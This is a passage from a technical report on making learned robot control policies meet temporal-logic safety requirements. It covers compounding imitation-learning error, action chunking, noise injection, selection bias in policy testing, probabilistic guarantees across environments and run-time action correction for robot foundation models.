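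Infeasible starts distort both testing and training. If starts are spread evenly between 1 and 2, even the best policy succeeds in only about 51% of runs. A success rate of 45% would then be close to the best possible, but would look poor to someone who didn't know which starts were infeasible. In training, runs from infeasible starts use up time, and if the reward is ρ, training may reduce the margin from other starts to make unavoidable failures slightly less severe. Failure from a feasible start can still reveal a bad policy. With the original motor, feedback succeeds from 1.5, so that start is feasible and the cut-off policy's failure there is due to the policy.

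*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) restricts training to initial states that can be shown to be feasible. A simulated robot must visit moving targets by certain deadlines. It can move in any direction up to a maximum speed, and a bounded disturbance affects its motion. The targets' maximum speeds are known, but their future paths are not. For each possible order of visits, the method calculates how much time would be left before each deadline in the worst case. An initial state is feasible if at least one order meets every deadline in this worst case.

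For a single target, the spare time is

deadline − (distance + target speed × deadline) / (robot speed − disturbance speed),

where the speeds are maximum values. Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to reach a charger 40 metres away. The robot moves at up to 1 metre per second, the disturbance at up to 0.2 and the charger at up to 0.1. The worst-case distance is 46 metres, which takes 57.5 seconds at 0.8 metres per second, so 2.5 seconds are left and the start qualifies. If the charger is 45 metres away, the spare time is −3.75 seconds and the method excludes the start. The robot could still arrive in 45 seconds if the charger stood still and there were no disturbance, so the calculation may exclude starts from which the robot would often succeed.

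Yüksel and colleagues start every training episode from a random state in the feasible set because this helps policies generalise. A filter then adjusts the policy's action whenever little spare time remains. In one task, the robot had to reach one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 time steps, and it satisfied this requirement in 99.56% of cases during training. In a harder task, with two randomly moving targets and a moving charger, the rate was 95.2%.

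Yüksel and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to late arrivals. When the speed limit makes the required correction impossible, the filter relaxes its condition instead of stopping. These rates are therefore for the policy and the filter together, from starts chosen to be feasible. The experiments do not measure how often the policy would succeed from the same starts without the filter.

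## When the learned policy errs

In imitation learning, a neural network learns to copy an expert, which can be a controller or a person. The network's actions will differ slightly from the expert's. If the expert meets a requirement with a comfortable margin, that margin guarantees that the network also meets the requirement only if the network's trajectory stays closer to the expert's than the margin. Copying the training data accurately does not ensure this.

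### Three measures of error

The policy error in a state is the gap between the network's action and the expert's. The training error, which training is meant to reduce, is the average policy error over the states in the training data. The rollout error is the average over the states that the network itself reaches. The theorem about margins uses the sup distance between the two trajectories rather than either average.

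In the running example, let the expert be u = −0.7x and every demonstration start at 1, so the data contain only the positive states 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Suppose the network outputs −0.7x − 0.05 for positive x, but −0.05 for negative x, where it has no data. The policy error is 0.05 in every training state. If the error were 0.05 everywhere, feedback would keep the separation within 0.1, and a margin of at least 0.9 would remain.

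| Step | Expert's state | Network's state | Policy error in the network's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.004 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.0002 | −0.96 | 0.72 |
| 16 | about 0 | −2.26 | 1.63 |
| 20 | about 0 | −4.95 | 3.52 |

The small errors push the state below zero at step 4. The network does not correct negative states, so the state moves further away at every step and violates the requirement at step 16. Over the 20 steps, the training error is 0.05, the rollout error is about 0.77 and the sup distance is about 4.95.

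More accurate training only delays the failure. When the training error is reduced from 0.01 to 0.001, the state passes −2 at step 42 instead of step 26.

### Exponential growth in stable systems

The system in this example is unstable without control, but Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable both with the expert and without any control.

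In this setting, states and actions are continuous, and the dynamics are deterministic but unknown to the learner. The expert's action is a smooth function of the current state. The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each and cannot try out actions or ask the expert for more demonstrations.

The stability assumption is strong. For any two initial states and any two sequences of inputs, there are constants C ≥ 1 and r < 1 such that

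‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C rᵗ ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C Σ r^(t−k) ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

where the sum runs over k from 1 to t. The effect of any difference therefore fades exponentially. For the expert's closed loop, u is whatever one adds to the expert's action. In the running example, the closed loop satisfies the condition with C = 1 and r = 0.5, but the uncontrolled system does not satisfy it.

The main theorem concerns a family of such systems in which some learning algorithm reaches a training error of about ε = n^(−s/k). The integers k and s describe how hard the expert's behaviour is to learn. For every algorithm that returns what Simchowitz and colleagues call a simple policy, the family contains a system on which the expected cost exceeds the expert's by at least

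C₂ min(1.05^H ε, 1/(M L²)).

The cost is a sum over the steps, C₂ is a constant, and L and M limit the policy's steepness and curvature. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If k = s = 2, then ε = 1/n, so below the cap each additional 100 steps requires about 130 times as many demonstrations to keep the bound the same. A companion theorem shows that large errors occur with at least a fixed probability, so the average is not explained by rare, extreme errors.

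A simple policy's average action is a smooth function of the current state, and any randomness in its actions has the same distribution in every state. Simple policies include smooth deterministic networks and networks with fixed Gaussian noise. The result holds however the learner obtains the policy, including by behaviour cloning, which fits the expert's actions directly, and by reinforcement learning from a fixed data set. The result is worst-case, so it does not imply that imitation will fail on a particular robot.

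### Why the expert's stability does not carry over

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in part of the data but need different control. For one choice of the proof's parameter, with state (y, z) and action (u, v), they are:

| | Next y | Next z | Expert's action (u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.5y + 0.75z + u | −0.75y + v | (−1.5y − 0.75z, 0.75y) |
| System B | −0.875y + 0.75z + u | v | (0.875y − 0.75z, 0) |

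Both systems are stable without control, and each expert brings its own system to zero in one step. Near zero, the demonstrations contain only states with y = 0, where both experts take the action (−0.75z, 0). The data therefore do not reveal which system the learner has.

Suppose the learner copies this action and adds a response ay to u. Each step then multiplies y by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B. The expert's choice for A, a = −1.5, multiplies y by −2.375 in B. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which multiplies the size of y by 1.1875 in both systems. Whatever a is, a small error in y grows by at least 18.75% per step in one of the systems, which compounds to about 31-fold over 20 steps. The initial error comes from another region of the state space, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate.

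Stability is thus a property of a policy and a system together. One can treat the network's policy error as a disturbance to the expert's stable loop, but its size depends on the states that the network reaches. In the running example, suppose the policy error is at most ε + κe at a distance e from the expert's trajectory. The separation then satisfies

e(t+1) ≤ (0.5 + κ) e(t) + ε.

If κ is below 0.5, the separation never exceeds ε/(0.5 − κ). The network in the table has κ = 0.7, so the separation can grow by a factor of 1.2 per step. Low training error makes ε small but does not necessarily limit κ.

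Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if the network's own closed loop is stable. The excess cost is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − r) times the training error, no matter how long the run is. Engineers who know the dynamics can reject any network that fails a stability test, such as the contraction test that Harapanahalli and colleagues build into training.

If the system may be unstable without control, the worst-case growth factor rises to 2^H. This bound applies to every kind of policy, including randomized ones and ones that depend on history, provided the state has enough dimensions for the horizon.

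### Chunks, randomness and noisy demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several policies on a stable system built for the proof. As one behaviour-cloning policy trained, its validation error on held-out expert data fell while its largest deviation in actual runs rose. Lowest validation error would therefore have been a poor criterion for choosing a controller.

Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, deviated less. Executing 4 or 8 actions before observing the state again (action chunking) reduced the deviation further. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but over longer runs they did better than all the learned policies because the system is stable on its own. Random actions would be useless for a task that requires purposeful control.

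Diffusion policies and chunked policies are not simple in the theorem's sense. A scalar example shows how a more complex policy can help. Suppose x(t+1) is either 1.2x(t) + u(t) or −1.2x(t) + u(t), and the learner does not know which. Any fixed rule u = kx makes errors grow by at least 20% per step in one of the two cases. If the policy instead alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x, one of the first two actions brings the state exactly to zero, and the error grows by at most a factor of 2.4 before that.

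*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains that chunking works when the uncontrolled system is stable, because deviations fade during a chunk, before the network can react to them badly. The paper proves that, for sufficiently long chunks, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the training error, whatever the horizon. The trajectory error J is the expected sum over steps of the squared differences in state and action, with each step's contribution capped at 1.

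A small J also limits how often the sup distance exceeds a margin. In any run where the sup distance reaches some r ≤ 1, the sum is at least r², so at most a fraction J/r² of runs reach r. With J = 0.01 and an expert margin of 0.5 on every run, the network violates the requirement in at most 4% of runs.

In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action did not have the same benefit. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, chunking ruined performance. Chunking would not help in the example used throughout this report either, because that system is also unstable without feedback.

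For systems like these, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues recommend noise injection. The expert's chosen action goes into the data, but the robot executes that action plus random noise. The demonstrations then include states slightly off the expert's path and the actions that lead back. In the running example, noise would push some demonstrations below zero and supply the missing data. If half the demonstrations are noisy and the policy and dynamics are smooth, the trajectory error is at most proportional to the horizon times the training error, instead of growing exponentially with the horizon.

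On HalfCheetah, this method performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which collect data in several rounds. When the noise level was high, recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance, because the network learned to reproduce the noise.

### Choosing the best of several policies

Even if an engineer measures margins on the network's own runs, using those margins to choose the network can bias the result. Suppose ten networks are equally good. On each run, ρ is equally likely to take any value between −0.2 and 0.8, so each network fails in 20% of runs. The engineer tests each on five runs and keeps the one whose lowest ρ is highest.

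A network chosen before testing would pass all five runs only 33% of the time, and its lowest ρ would average about −0.03. But the chance that at least one of the ten networks passes every run is 98%, and the network selected for its test results has a median lowest ρ of about 0.22. The selected network therefore usually appears to have a safe margin, although it still fails in 20% of runs. This does not contradict the theorem, because each recorded margin is correct for its own run.

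The remedy is to choose the network first and then test it on new runs. In 20 new runs, the chosen network would fail four times on average and would have about a 1% chance of passing them all. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) follows this procedure, drawing its test episodes independently of both training and model selection. If the engineer changes the network after seeing the test results, the next test needs new runs too.

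Without new runs, one can correct for the number of candidates. If a network chosen from N candidates passes all n of its runs, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is at most

1 − (0.05/N)^(1/n).

For five runs, this bound is 45% for one candidate and 65% for ten. For 300 runs, it is 1.0% and 1.8%, so the correction adds little when there are many runs. The correction does not work for training itself, because training searches through an unknown number of possible networks. Engineers need the same correction when they use the risk estimates of Cleaveland and colleagues to pick the least risky of several neural-network controllers, unless they test the chosen controller on new runs.

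Comparing policies requires more runs than many robot experiments include. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent runs per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Even if a policy succeeds in all 20 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 83.2%. The survey also warns that runs may not be independent if they share a setup or an operator.

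Stopping a test as soon as the results look good introduces a similar bias. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a sequential test, N-SCORE, that allows early stopping while limiting the probability of a wrong conclusion.

### Bounding the policy error around the path

To guarantee from the expert's margin that the network meets the requirement, we need to bound the policy error in all states near the expert's path, including those without data. Suppose the expert's closed loop satisfies the stability condition with constants C and r. If the policy error is at most (1 − r)d/C in every state within d of the expert's state at the same step, then the sup distance between the two trajectories is at most d. The proof uses the same induction as the earlier bound for disturbances, applied in a tube of radius d. If d is smaller than the expert's margin, the network meets the requirement.

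Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove a version for smooth systems that needs this bound mainly in the directions action errors can move the state. The deviation in other directions is much smaller, of order d², so the network's behaviour matters less there.

In the running example, the policy error may be at most 0.5d. The network that ignores negative states exceeds this limit for every d, because its error at −d is 0.05 + 0.7d. Another network could have the same training error and the same outputs on positive states, but use −0.6x − 0.05 on negative ones. Its error at −d is 0.05 + 0.1d, so it is within the limit at d = 0.125 and keeps a margin of at least 0.875.

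Checking the condition is difficult because it covers infinitely many states. One way is to test the policy at grid points and use a Lipschitz constant to bound the error between them. Suppose the policy error is at most 0.15 at every grid point and changes by at most 3 per unit of distance. If every state in the tube is within 0.1 of a grid point, the error is at most 0.45 throughout. In the running example, this certifies d = 0.9. The tube lies between −1 and 2, so 15 grid points are enough. A comparable grid in six dimensions would need 15⁶, or about 11 million points.

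### Success in new environments

Random testing avoids this difficulty, but it bounds only the failure rate for random starts. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) extends the idea to new environments, which may differ in dynamics, goals and initial states. Its guarantee applies to any fixed policy, however it was trained.

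Uncertainty arises because the engineer sees only some of the possible environments and, in each one, only some of the possible runs. Schnitzer and colleagues first compute a lower bound on the policy's performance in each sampled environment, then combine these bounds into a statement about the next environment from the same distribution. If performance means the probability that ρ is positive, the result might be that, with 99% confidence, the policy meets the requirement in at least 90% of runs in at least 95% of new environments.

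In the paper's introductory example, an agent must take five steps without slipping, and the probability p of a slip at each step varies between environments. The success rate is (1 − p)⁵, so a success rate of at least 90% requires p to be at most about 2.1%. With 250 sampled environments and 1,000 runs in each, the bounds at 99% confidence lie close to the true values.

A simple version of the calculation shows how the number of runs and the number of environments each affect the guarantee. Suppose the policy succeeds in at least 97.4% of 1,000 runs in each of 250 environments. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then shows with 99.5% confidence that its true success rate is at least 90% in all 250. If more than about 2.1% of all environments had a success rate below 90%, the chance of drawing none of them in 250 attempts would be below 0.5%. So, with 99%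 confidence, the policy reaches 90% in at least 97.9% of new environments. With only 20 environments, the 97.9% would fall to about 77%, even with a million runs in each.

As with random starts, the number of samples does not depend on the dimension of the state, but the new environment must come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If the engineer wants guarantees for several conditions at once, the confidence calculation must cover all of them. *CORE-RL* (2026) notes this for policies under different levels of noise, and runs 10,000 tests for each combination of policy and perturbation.

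### Correcting actions at run time

Another approach checks the network's actions before the robot executes them, as the F-16 shields do. Recent work applies this to robot foundation models, large networks that are trained on many tasks and turn camera images and instructions into actions. The models in these experiments assign a probability to each of a few actions, such as "move forward" or "turn left", so software can change the probabilities without retraining the network.

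*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple motion model to predict the next state for each action. Its hard method removes every action that would violate an STL requirement. Its soft method uses the robustness value to favour safer actions but still allows unsafe ones. The paper compares both methods with a filter that replaces an unsafe action with a default, such as turning on the spot.

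The table gives results for three models in simulated homes, where the robot must find an object while staying out of randomly placed forbidden regions. Each cell shows the percentage of 200 runs that satisfied the requirement, followed by the percentage that completed the task.

| Method | SPOC | FLaRe | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.0 / 82.5 | 75.5 / 82.0 | 77.0 / 82.5 |
| Filter with default actions | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 75.5 |
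| Hard method | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 100 / 78.5 |
| Soft method | 93.0 / 76.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |

Kapoor and colleagues also combined the hard method with SafeVLA, a model whose training already penalises unsafe behaviour. The hard method removed most of the violations that remained after this training, lowering a measure of safety violations from 0.205 to 0.015, but task success also fell from 86.5% to 82.0%.

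Predicting one step ahead is enough for these robots because they can always stop and turn. It would not be enough for a fast-moving car, which may be unable to avoid a wall by the time the collision is predicted. Nor would it be enough for enforcing a deadline, which a robot can miss even if no single action is a violation.

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) handles deadlines by adding a backup policy trained only to satisfy the STL formula. The software simulates each possible action followed by the backup policy until the end of the formula's time span. It keeps the actions whose simulated trajectories have positive ρ and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This is the smallest change to the model's probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that excludes all the other actions.

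If the simulation is exact and the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the initial state, the whole run satisfies the formula. Every permitted action leaves the robot in a state from which the backup policy can still satisfy it, so the next step always has at least one permitted action.

In the main experiment, a robot had to find a laptop, visit three regions within 180 steps, and avoid two others. Yüksel and Aksaray tried two backup policies, one trained with TGPO and one with a reward based on a funnel of narrowing limits. The table shows how often each model found the laptop in 200 runs.

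| Method | STL requirement met | SPOC | PoliFormer | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Funnel backup | 100% | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| TGPO backup | 100% | 59.0% | 85.0% | 95.5% |

The uncorrected models never met the requirement because they had no information about it. With correction, SPOC lost the most task success. It was trained only by imitation, while the other two models' training included reinforcement learning. Yüksel and Aksaray note that imitation-trained policies struggle in states outside their demonstrations, and corrections can lead a robot into such states. Runtime correction can therefore enforce a safety requirement but reduce success at the main task.

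The proof relies on an exact simulation, which no real robot has. Kapoor and colleagues tested their method with random errors of about 1 cm and 1 degree per step, and satisfaction fell only slightly. A margin could help with larger errors. If the real trajectory always stays within d of the simulated one when the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy, the software could require a simulated ρ above d instead of above zero. If no action passes, the robot follows the backup policy, which still satisfies the formula because the previous check allowed for the error. This would guarantee that the robot satisfies the formula however badly the network errs, provided that the backup policy's simulated margin exceeds d at the start.
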